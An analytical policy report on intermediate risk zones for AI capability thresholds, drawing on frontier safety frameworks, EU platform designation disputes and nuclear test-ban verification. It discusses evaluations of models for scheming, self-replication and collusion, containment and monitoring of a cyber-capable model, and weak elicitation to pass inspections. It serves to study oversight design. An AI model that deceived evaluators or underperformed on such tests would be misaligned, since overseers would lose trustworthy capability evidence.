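### False alarms that last

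The same memory that prevents switching can also preserve a mistake. How serious this is depends on the model's true success rate:

| True success rate | Share of time with full duties, single cutoff at 60 | Share of time, in at 63 and out after two low results | Average stay after entry under the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (acceptable) | 3% | 1.4% | 7 months |
| 55% | 18% | 22% | 13 months |
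| 60% | 54% | 87% | 5½ years |

A clearly acceptable model spends *less* time under full duties with hysteresis than with the single cutoff. It stays longer after a false alarm, but the higher entry threshold makes false alarms much rarer. The objection is stronger for models between the two reference rates. A model with a true rate of 60% could stay under full duties for longer than anyone would want to use it. Whether that is a mistake depends on how dangerous such a model is, which the regulator had to judge when it chose the rates.

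The table covers only errors due to chance. A faulty method can produce the same wrong result every quarter, in which case waiting for a low score may not help.

The adult video site Stripchat had a problem of this kind under the DSA. ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026) reports that its owner, Technius, declared 31.8 million monthly users in the EU in 2023, using data from the analytics company Similarweb. Technius had excluded 49% of visitors because they left without really using the site. The Commission thought the data already left out most such visits, so it put the figure at more than 62 million and designated Stripchat as a very large platform in December 2023. Similarweb later revised its method and estimated 37.3 million for the same period, well below the threshold.

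Stripchat's designation ended in May 2025, when the Commission found that the site had been below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA* (2025), the extra duties would stop four months after that. A newly designated service has four months to comply, so Stripchat had the extra duties for about 17 months based on a number that now looks wrong. The general duties that apply to smaller sites continued, and on the day the Commission announced the end of the designation, it also opened an investigation into suspected breaches.

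Technius lost its court case in October 2026, though the ruling can still be appealed on points of law. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the judges assessed the Commission's decision on the data available at the time, reasoning that letting later revisions undo it would create serious legal uncertainty. This is a sensible way to judge whether officials acted lawfully, but it makes a court the wrong place to correct an honest measurement error. Courts are also slow. Desmarais and Hajdari (2026), in *EU court partially sides with Meta*, report that Facebook Marketplace won the annulment of its "gatekeeper" status under a different EU law a year after the Commission had removed it.

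An AI rule therefore needs a quick way to correct errors alongside the slow exit. If a developer shows that answers had leaked or that the grader was faulty, the laboratory should rescore or repeat the test within weeks, and the regulator should remove the duties if the corrected score doesn't justify them. A new low score alone shouldn't count as an error, because every developer would then use the quick route and the exit threshold would have no effect.

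### Duties that can't be imposed again

If a regulator lifts duties by mistake, it can reimpose them only while the model stays on the developer's servers, because nobody can recall published weights.

Entry therefore matters more than exit for a model whose developer plans to release the weights. The evaluation before release is decisive, because quarterly testing afterwards can't correct a miss. Lifting an existing ban on release is just as irreversible as an ordinary release. A regulator could reduce monitoring of a banned model after two low results, but still require a longer test, with outside attempts to restore its dangerous abilities, before allowing the weights to be released.

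## Which AI safety frameworks already have an intermediate zone?

The clearest example is the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in China, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones with different rules for each. Anthropic and OpenAI use ordinary thresholds, but both have put safeguards on a model while they were unsure whether it had crossed one. No framework appears to have everything an intermediate zone needs: boundaries defined by scores, duties fixed in advance, a retest for doubtful results and a rule for lifting the duties.

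### Yellow lines and red lines

The Chinese scheme goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper that proposed a red line for extreme dangers and a yellow line below it to warn that a model was approaching the red line. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need more rigorous checks and stronger safety measures.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, built a risk management framework around these lines in 2025. The laboratory then applied it to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). A model in the green zone is suitable for routine deployment with continuous monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it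 has reduced the risks enough.

The lines come from an analysis of how harm could happen. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to one. Each scenario combines the setting where the model runs, the person or fault that could trigger the harm, and the ability that makes the harm possible. For a cyberattack, these might be a model with internet access, a criminal group, and the ability to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Tests then check whether the model has that ability.

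This method starts from a dangerous scenario rather than a score, so someone still has to decide how many tasks a model must solve before the scenario becomes realistic.

The yellow zone is partly an intermediate zone and partly an extra tier, because the framework treats models that are clearly moderately dangerous the same way as models for which the evidence is unclear.

### Results for 18 models in July 2025

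Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and finished in July 2025. No model crossed a red line.

| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
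| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

(The laboratory gave no zone for collusion because that risk depends on more than the abilities of a single model.)

Three zones can still leave a model unclassified, as the results for biology and chemistry show. Shanghai AI Laboratory could not say whether most models were green or yellow, and thought a firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. Its ratings also differed slightly between biology tests. On a six-step scale, it rated the models at two for finding errors in laboratory protocols and at three for knowledge of biological hazards.

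So the doubt was about the yellow line. A scheme with a yellow zone for models near the red line still needs a rule for models near the yellow line.

Persuasion raises a different problem, because a zone that holds most models does little to direct scrutiny. The zone may also require limits on deployment that developers can no longer enforce. Thirteen of the 18 models had publicly available weights and five were proprietary, so if most of the 18 were yellow for persuasion, at least five of the yellow models were ones that anyone could already download.

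The colours can also hide changes in the scores. The laboratory found that newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion, yet every model stayed green for cyberattacks. A regulator who saw only the colours would have missed an important decline, so the laboratory should publish the scores too.

These results are weak evidence about current models. Shanghai AI Laboratory published version 1.5 of its report in February 2026, and by September OpenAI had placed a model in its highest category for cyberattacks.

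### A yellow zone for open-weight models

Controlled deployment makes sense only while the developer controls the model, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the zones for models whose weights anyone can download. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, and published it in November 2026. It accompanies Framework 2.0, the newer version of the scheme from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

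In Framework 2.0, the main safeguards for the yellow zone are identity checks on users, filters on what goes into and comes out of the model, and oversight of where it runs. All of them stop working once somebody has downloaded the weights. The open-weight framework replaces them with rules about release:

| Zone | Release rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Full release of the weights | The risk stays broadly acceptable even if somebody modifies the model for harmful purposes |
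| Yellow | Restricted or staged release | The developer and the hosting platforms take measures that make the risk tolerable |
| Red | No release for now | The model has crossed a red line and awaits re-evaluation |

Restricted release can mean access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users only, or a service hosted by the company while it decides whether to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example. Citing the danger of misuse, the company first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

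A staged release gives the developer time and information, which are useful if the developer is prepared to stop. It protects the public only while the stages last. If a model is still in the yellow zone after evaluation, publishing its weights later removes the restrictions that made the risk tolerable. Limiting downloads to approved users has a similar weakness, since one of those users could share the weights. For open-weight models, the yellow zone works best if the developer withholds the weights until the model qualifies as green.

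Safeguards built into the model itself are a weak substitute. Tse and colleagues report that training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge. Removing hazardous material from the training data seems to give much longer-lasting protection, but a developer who learns that a finished model is in the yellow zone would have to retrain it to use that method.

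### Lower edges for open weights

The open-weight framework also recommends lower thresholds for open-weight models than for models that stay on a company's servers, because nobody can monitor or withdraw an open-weight model after release, many more people can misuse it, and somebody with money and expertise can make it more capable through further training. A skilled team can also remove the safeguards and publish the result for people who could never have done it themselves.

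Suppose that, in the 100-task test, further training can raise a model's true success rate by five percentage points. A model with a true rate of 60% on release could then reach the dangerous rate of 65%, and one at 45% could reach the acceptable rate of 50%. With the same error limits as before, the intermediate zone moves from 57–62 down to 52–57.

A laboratory could instead carry out the further training itself, test the modified model and keep the original edges. Tse and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, along with lower thresholds. A regulator who lowers the edges by five points and also tests the modified model counts the same gain twice. A lower edge could still be right if it is meant to allow for the lack of monitoring or the larger number of possible attackers.

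The framework does not put numbers on any of this. It calls for an overall judgement in which society's ability to withstand attacks is a fourth factor, so the same AI capability could be acceptable in a well-defended society and unacceptable in another. The harm does depend on local defences, but weights published in one country can be used in any other, so a developer who looked only at its home country's defences would set the edge too high.

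The framework also recommends scaling scrutiny to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one far below them needs only light checks. This saves effort on models that add little danger, but the standard loosens as the best closed models improve. The framework partly accounts for this by warning that small increases in risk can add up over many releases and advising developers to review periodically whether the threshold needs to change.

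Its rule for retests is more precise. Developers should retest the affected parts after any material change in the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. This addresses the risk of relying on an old result for a changed model, but it doesn't cover an unchanged model that gets a doubtful score.

### Screening before a full assessment

Google DeepMind and Microsoft both test models in stages, which allows a form of intermediate result. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set an "alert threshold" for early-warning tests. A model that reaches it may reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing, so the company examines it more closely. Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework starts with a relatively quick check of leading indicators, and a model that does well enough gets a deeper assessment.

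Both arrangements resemble the retest in the two-batch plan, since the first result determines only whether to investigate. They save money when most models are far from dangerous. The first stage has to be very sensitive, though, because a dangerous model it misses never gets the better test.

Anthropic's early testing used a warning point, or "yellow line", and its first safety policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" so that tests would trigger a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. The buffer was a guard band for both errors in the tests and growth between them. Repeated tests are enough to set a guard band for measurement error, but covering future growth requires a forecast. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. It had no technique that could confidently predict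 how much a model's abilities would grow, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's policy originally rested on commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will add these safeguards". It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 adds protection against theft of the model weights and against misuse, mainly by people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. To counter misuse, the company used classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's replies and block dangerous content.

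In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. In effect, it applied the full duties by default when in doubt. This was relatively easy because the safeguards existed and, as Anthropic (2026) later wrote, the burden on the company was reasonable. The same default would be much harder to keep if the duty prevented the company from releasing or developing a model.

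Anthropic described the underlying problem in February 2026 as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that the company supported also had ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

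This ambiguity is mostly different from the noise in the 100-task test. A model that solves 95 of 100 easy questions has a fairly precise score, but it remains unclear whether somebody who gets such answers can produce a weapon. More questions of the same kind would make the score more precise without resolving this, so a two-batch retest would waste effort. The second test has to be harder or more realistic.

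Anthropic had a similar difficulty with AI R&D-4, its threshold for AI research. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to set out the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5.

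That promise is a useful design for an intermediate duty. Showing that one model is more capable than another is much easier than showing that it has reached an absolute level of danger. A written report is also little enough work that the company can require one before determining whether the model has reached that level.

### What Anthropic changed in its policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company planned to do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also introduced a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals, and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It did not make the zone of ambiguity a formal part of the policy with fixed duties for models inside it.

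Besides ambiguity, Anthropic blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. Under the new version, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

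Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, since the company can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust its judgement. That seems right about the policy's legal and practical force, but Anthropic has carried out at least one of its plans. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of the target date.

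For a model in the intermediate zone, though, the loss of fixed duties matters a great deal. The risk reports may give outsiders more information about a borderline model than the old policy did, but no rule determines what has to happen next.

### CB-1, CB-2 and the missing step

Anthropic's newer policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in a system card and concluded that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2. It introduced protective measures in response to both thresholds.

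Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold only two weeks earlier, in version 3.3 of its policy on 26 May, and said the change was meant to follow the threat of concern more closely. A better definition is worth having, and the timing proves nothing about the motive, but changing a threshold so soon before a classification invites suspicion. A regulator could avoid this by applying the new threshold only to models whose testing had not yet begun.

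A more basic objection is that thresholds like CB-2 describe an end state, such as the ability to help someone develop a novel weapon from beginning to end. Testing that directly would be unethical. Evaluators therefore need strong evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it hasn't. This biases the findings towards "not crossed", even if everybody is honest.

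To see how large the bias could be, suppose making a weapon takes five steps and a model can help with all of them. If tests have a 90% chance of showing this at each step, independently of the others, the chance that they show it for all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A rule that requires evidence for all five steps would miss the other 41% of such models.

One proposal is to keep the end state as a red line and add intermediate warning levels below it, tied to steps a company can measure. A level might depend on how long novices using the model take to finish a laboratory task, or how often an expert has to correct them. The company would set these levels in advance. Evidence about part of the process would then count in favour of stronger safeguards, and the company would have to justify not acting.

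The proposal could easily create the opposite bias. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of seeming to help at each of five steps, and one positive result is enough for a warning, 41% of harmless models will trigger a warning. On these assumptions, requiring three positive results out of five would flag 99% of fully capable models and fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. A model may be excellent at four steps that any competent student could manage and useless at the fifth, which stops most attackers. The warning levels should therefore focus on the bottlenecks and test knowledge separately from practical work. Choosing the bottlenecks takes expertise that the proposal does not supply, and publishing them in detail could help an attacker. Even so, a few imperfect levels set in advance would leave less room for self-serving interpretation than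 an end state that nobody can test.

### A factor of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

Anthropic also has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the company came extremely close to it in 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter piece based on the company's stock market filings, describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change.

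Anthropic's August risk report estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which reviewed an unredacted copy, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. It thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

An estimate of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. A policy with an intermediate zone from, say, 1.5 to 2.5 would have made the exact figure much less important. Anthropic would have been well inside the zone in August, with some duties already in force, while the two organisations worked out whether the true figure was more likely to be above or below 2.

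On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

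There is a strong case for letting a forecast trigger the duties here, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has accelerated, the research behind the acceleration is already finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder for others to check than a test score. They can repeat a test, but to check a forecast they need the data behind it, and Anthropic redacted some of that data from METR's public assessment out of concern that it could help other developers go faster.

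The early warning was also less useful than it could have been, because the company was still "evaluating the implications" when it declared the threshold met. Its policy does contain plans for this situation, such as keeping central records of critical development work and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November the company announced a stricter safety standard for training new models and moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. The delay may well be a better response than anything in the old policy, but the company chose it after the threshold was met and could have chosen something weaker.

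### How OpenAI handled the doubt about Astra

OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra, from the first doubt in August 2026 to the Critical classification in September, came closest to a working intermediate zone. OpenAI said at the time that the doubt arose from several days of internal evaluations and from expert assessments.

Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) summarises two ways a model can reach the Critical level. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Words like "many" and "well-protected" leave much doubt about whether a model qualifies, even when the test scores are precise.

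While testing continued, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted and guarded the weights more closely, ran the model in isolated environments, and monitored it for dangerous actions. Help Net Security notes that the company handled doubts about biology the same way in 2025. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

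On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. Two weeks later, OpenAI settled on the stricter classification. If Astra had been below the threshold, the only loss would have been a few weeks of slower work on one model, but one case isn't enough to tell how often such precautions would be unnecessary.

The next case was easier because OpenAI reused the protections it had built for Astra. In October, it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also met the Critical threshold, to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. Much of the work required by the threshold was therefore done for the first model to cross it. A regulator should expect the fiercest disputes to be over that first classification, particularly when no safeguards exist yet.

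### Revisions in October and November 2026

Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, but the October assessment of Terra still used the April 2025 version. By November, the company had added another layer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Reviewers assess the model and its safeguards together.

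Under this arrangement, a model whose safety is in doubt can stay at its current stage. OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Staying at an earlier stage is a natural requirement for an intermediate zone, because the company can still release the model later. But the delay is expensive, so the company will be under strong pressure to resolve the doubt in favour of release.

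On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold, for the industry as a whole. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed agreed levels of capability. The levels would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

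Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln pᵢ, for i from 1 to N)

Here *N* is the number of pieces of text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as somebody choosing between ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

Using perplexity would nearly remove sampling noise, since a laboratory can average over millions of pieces of text instead of a hundred tasks, but the remaining problems are worse. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A zone sized to the small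 random error would be narrow but miss most of the real uncertainty, so OpenAI is right to want other evaluations alongside perplexity.

### Are these intermediate zones in the strict sense?

They all have some of the parts:

| Scheme | Where the edges lie | What applies in the middle | When testers look again | How restrictions end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | At threat scenarios, which tests then check | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Continuous monitoring | A suspension ends when the risks are low enough |
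| Tse and colleagues | At an overall judgement of four factors | Restricted or staged release | After a material change to the model | Re-evaluation before release, no way back after it |
| Anthropic | At written descriptions, plus a doubling for AI research | Safeguards that the company chooses | In a risk report every three to six months | When the company decides |
| OpenAI | At written descriptions | For Astra, tighter security and a partial pause | For Astra, in further evaluations | A halt ends when the company has specified Critical-standard safeguards |

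The Chinese schemes are the best at fixing the type of duty in advance, although "stronger safeguards" still leaves much for the developer to decide. Anthropic's doubling is the most precise boundary, but it is a single cutoff. Developers mostly retest at set intervals or when the model changes. OpenAI did retest Astra because of a doubtful result, as an intermediate zone requires, but it set its own timetable.

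As the last column shows, where these schemes specify how a restriction ends, the condition is mostly adequate safeguards or low remaining risk rather than a lower score. This is sensible for a dangerous model, because its abilities will not fade with time, but it works badly after a false alarm, when the developer of a harmless model would have to build safeguards against a danger that doesn't exist. It also shifts the difficult judgement to whether the safeguards are good enough, and tests of safeguards have errors too.

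OpenAI could turn its handling of Astra into a rule with few additions. It would need to specify which results count as "cannot rule out", keep the same interim restrictions, and commit in advance to a deadline, a default outcome and an outside retest on harder tasks.

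## Could states use graduated zones when their test results differ?

States could use graduated zones, though a 1974 nuclear treaty shows that zones can fail as well as help. The treaty set a limit that each side could measure only roughly, so both agreed to excuse occasional small breaches. Even so, the United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations for most of the 1980s, probably because it didn't adequately account for differences in rock between the two countries' test sites. Zones for AI would reduce false accusations between states, but they would first have to agree how to test, whose result counts and when to close a doubtful case.

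### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow in July 1974. The United States and the Soviet Union said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, although the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990.

Soviet officials first wanted a graded schedule of permitted tests. Timerbaev, a former Soviet negotiator, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that it would have allowed one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. The American delegation would not discuss numbers, and the Soviet side realised that such a complicated scheme would need stricter monitoring than it was prepared to accept. The leaders therefore settled on a single yield limit.

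Accounts of how they chose it differ. Timerbaev heard from a former deputy of Henry Kissinger that the US military wanted 600 kilotons, that Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister agreed on 200, and that Nixon then insisted on 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that an American agency recommended 75, Nixon proposed 100, and Kissinger raised it to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. In both versions the number came from bargaining and had little to do with the accuracy of the instruments.

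The negotiators did recognise that a sharp limit would cause technical problems. The Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces an understanding that the two sides discussed between 1974 and 1976. Under it, one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as a violation, but they would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

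This understanding works like an intermediate zone with a vague upper edge, since nobody put a number on "slight". It also covers only errors in predicting a test's yield. Weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, so a test planned at 145 kilotons might produce 155, and the understanding excuses that. It does not mention a test that produces 140 kilotons but that the other country measures as 170. The later dispute was mostly about such measurement errors.

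### The dispute over seismic readings

The United States estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union. Analysts measured the size of the waves as a magnitude and converted it to a yield with a formula:

Magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

They took A and B from explosions of known yield, mainly in Nevada. In 1974, the method had an uncertainty of a "factor of two", which means that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If the errors follow the bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a reading above the limit is:

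| True yield | Reading above 150, factor of 2 | Reading above 150, factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | 13% | 0.1% |
| 140 kilotons | 42% | 30% |
| 200 kilotons | 79% | 98% |
| 300 kilotons | 97.5% | Over 99.9% |

The site correction caused a larger problem. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the cold, old rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same explosion therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had known about this kind of effect since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

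In 1977, the scientific panel that advised the US Air Force's monitoring centre agreed unanimously that Soviet readings needed a correction. But it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. If, for example, the rock doubled the apparent yield, half the correction on a logarithmic scale would leave readings too high by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and a legal test of 110 kilotons would on average read as about 155.

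The panel had in effect built a guard band into the measurement. Caution about a dangerous rival can justify a guard band, but the band belongs in the rule for deciding how to respond to a reading. With the band hidden in the site correction, a deliberately high figure could pass for a best estimate. An AI inspectorate that adds ten points to a score in case the host state held back should publish the raw score and the ten-point addition separately.

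In January 1984, President Reagan told Congress that Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. In the accompanying fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984), the administration mentioned the understanding about slight breaches and conceded that the evidence was ambiguous and that the government had been "unable to reach a definitive conclusion". The administration repeated the charge in December 1985 and in a March 1987 report (Reagan Library, 1987).

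Seismologists disputed it. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" on a failure to account for geology. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. All the estimates were within the scatter expected if both countries had complied.

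Ten readings in about fourteen years is less than one a year. Even if all ten had been real overshoots, that number would have been consistent with the 1970s understanding, provided the overshoots were slight, unintended and not bunched together.

The critics were not all independent of each other, since van der Vink also directed the congressional study. But the study cites similar statistical work by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to defend the Soviet record. This makes a strong case that the readings were consistent with compliance. Van der Vink and Paine also argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. That is harder to establish, although they quote a former Pentagon official who said some of his colleagues had that motive.

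In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured an explosion in Nevada together. American instruments in a hole near the bomb gave 155 to 163 kilotons, and Soviet seismic stations gave 140. The readings fell on opposite sides of the limit, yet the State Department declared the test "in conformity" and neither government accused the other. Discrepancies of similar size had looked suspicious in Soviet tests, but this time both sides had planned the measurement together and knew what the other had done.

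### Calibration has to come first

The original protocol addressed the site problem by requiring each country to give the other the yields of two explosions, as close to 150 kilotons as possible, from every geologically distinct part of its test sites. But the exchange depended on ratification, and American senators were reluctant to ratify the treaty because they doubted the measurements. The data that would have reduced their doubts did not arrive until June 1988.

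States that negotiate over AI should compare their methods on older models before duties depend on the results. Both sides can download the same open-weight model, which gives them an advantage over the nuclear negotiators, who had to trust the yields that the other side announced. Two methods that agree on a very weak model may still disagree on a strong one, so some of the reference models should score near the zone, just as the treaty called for explosions near the limit.

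### More scrutiny below the limit

In June 1990, the two governments agreed on a new protocol that increased scrutiny in steps well below the limit:

| Planned yield | Consequence under the 1990 protocol |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kilotons | The other country may inspect the site |
| Above 50 kilotons | It may also measure the yield from the shock wave near the explosion |
| Above 150 kilotons | Prohibited |

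To measure the shock wave, technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and record how quickly the blast crushes it. The Reagan administration claimed this method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but only above 50 kilotons, which may explain why the step is there. For a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance to the cable changes the result by about 50 kilotons.

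The steps depend on a test's planned yield, so they take effect before the explosion and a noisy reading can't trigger them. A country could try to avoid them by understating the yield. But if it declared 50 kilotons and exploded 150, even a seismic estimate with a factor-of-two error would have only about one chance in 1,000 of coming out at 50 or less.

A companion treaty on peaceful explosions, signed in 1976, had a similar middle range. Foreign observers could attend any group of explosions planned to exceed 150 kilotons in total. Between 100 and 150 kilotons, they could attend if both sides agreed it would be useful, for instance because the local geology made seismic readings unreliable. The observers had no right to see the explosive device or any information about its construction.

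An AI treaty could do the same with training compute. It might prohibit training runs above 10²⁶ operations, place inspectors at data centres for runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and leave smaller runs alone. (These numbers are illustrative.) The monitored range would give inspectors time to arrive before a run became illegal, and a tenfold range would leave room for error if they had to estimate compute from chips and electricity.

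Like any compute threshold, this range could only show which training runs to examine, and it would go out of date. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after about two years a run of 10²⁵ operations would produce an ability that once took 10²⁶. The treaty would need a way to lower its limits without a new negotiation each time.

The rule about observers is also worth copying. A host state will not hand its most capable model to a rival, but it could let inspectors run sealed tasks inside its own data centre and leave with the scores but no copy of the weights.

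### Nine possible results

Suppose a host state and an international inspectorate each test one model on 100 tasks, with green up to 56 successes, an intermediate zone from 57 to 62, and red from 63. Their results can combine in nine ways. A treaty could assign a first response to each:

| | Inspectorate: green | Inspectorate: intermediate | Inspectorate: red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Host: green** | No duties | Limited duties and a retest | Limited duties and an urgent comparison of methods |
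| **Host: intermediate** | Limited duties and a retest | Limited duties and a retest | Limited duties and an urgent retest |
| **Host: red** | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The table is deliberately lopsided. A host that reports red for its own model gives evidence against its own interest, and it probably knows better than anyone how to bring out the model's abilities. If the inspectorate gets green for the same model, the most likely explanation apart from chance is that the inspectors tested it less well.

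Honest testers will often land in different zones. If each draws its own tasks and both use the same method, the binomial distribution gives these frequencies:

| True success rate | Same zone | One zone apart | Two zones apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (acceptable) | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| 55% | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| 60% | 36% | 50% | 15% |
| 65% (dangerous) | 56% | 38% | 5% |
| 70% | 90% | 10% | 0.4% |

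A one-zone gap is therefore ordinary and should not lead to an accusation. A two-zone gap is rarer and deserves an investigation, but for a borderline model on a test this short, it is still weak evidence of bad faith. The smallest such gap, between 56 and 63, is only seven tasks, and the difference between two honestly reported scores has a standard deviation of about seven. The states should exchange scores as well as colours, because a gap between 45 and 75 is much stronger evidence than one between 56 and 63.

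The suspicious combination is a green result from the host and a red one from the inspectorate. Suppose the model's true rate is 65%, but the host uses weak elicitation that brings out only 55%. This combination then occurs about 43% of the time, compared with 3% if both parties test the model properly. But it also occurs about 7% of the time when two honest parties test a borderline model with a true rate of 60%. Suppose nine hosts in ten are honest and have the borderline model, while the tenth has the dangerous 65% model and weakens its test. About 60% of these suspicious results would then come from honest hosts.

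A repeated pattern is much more convincing. For borderline models, three honest hosts in a row would all get this result only about 0.04% of the time, compared with about 8% for three hosts with weak elicitation. But a consistent pattern can have an innocent cause, as it did when geology made the Soviet readings high, so the scores would not show whether a host weakened the test on purpose or used worse software.

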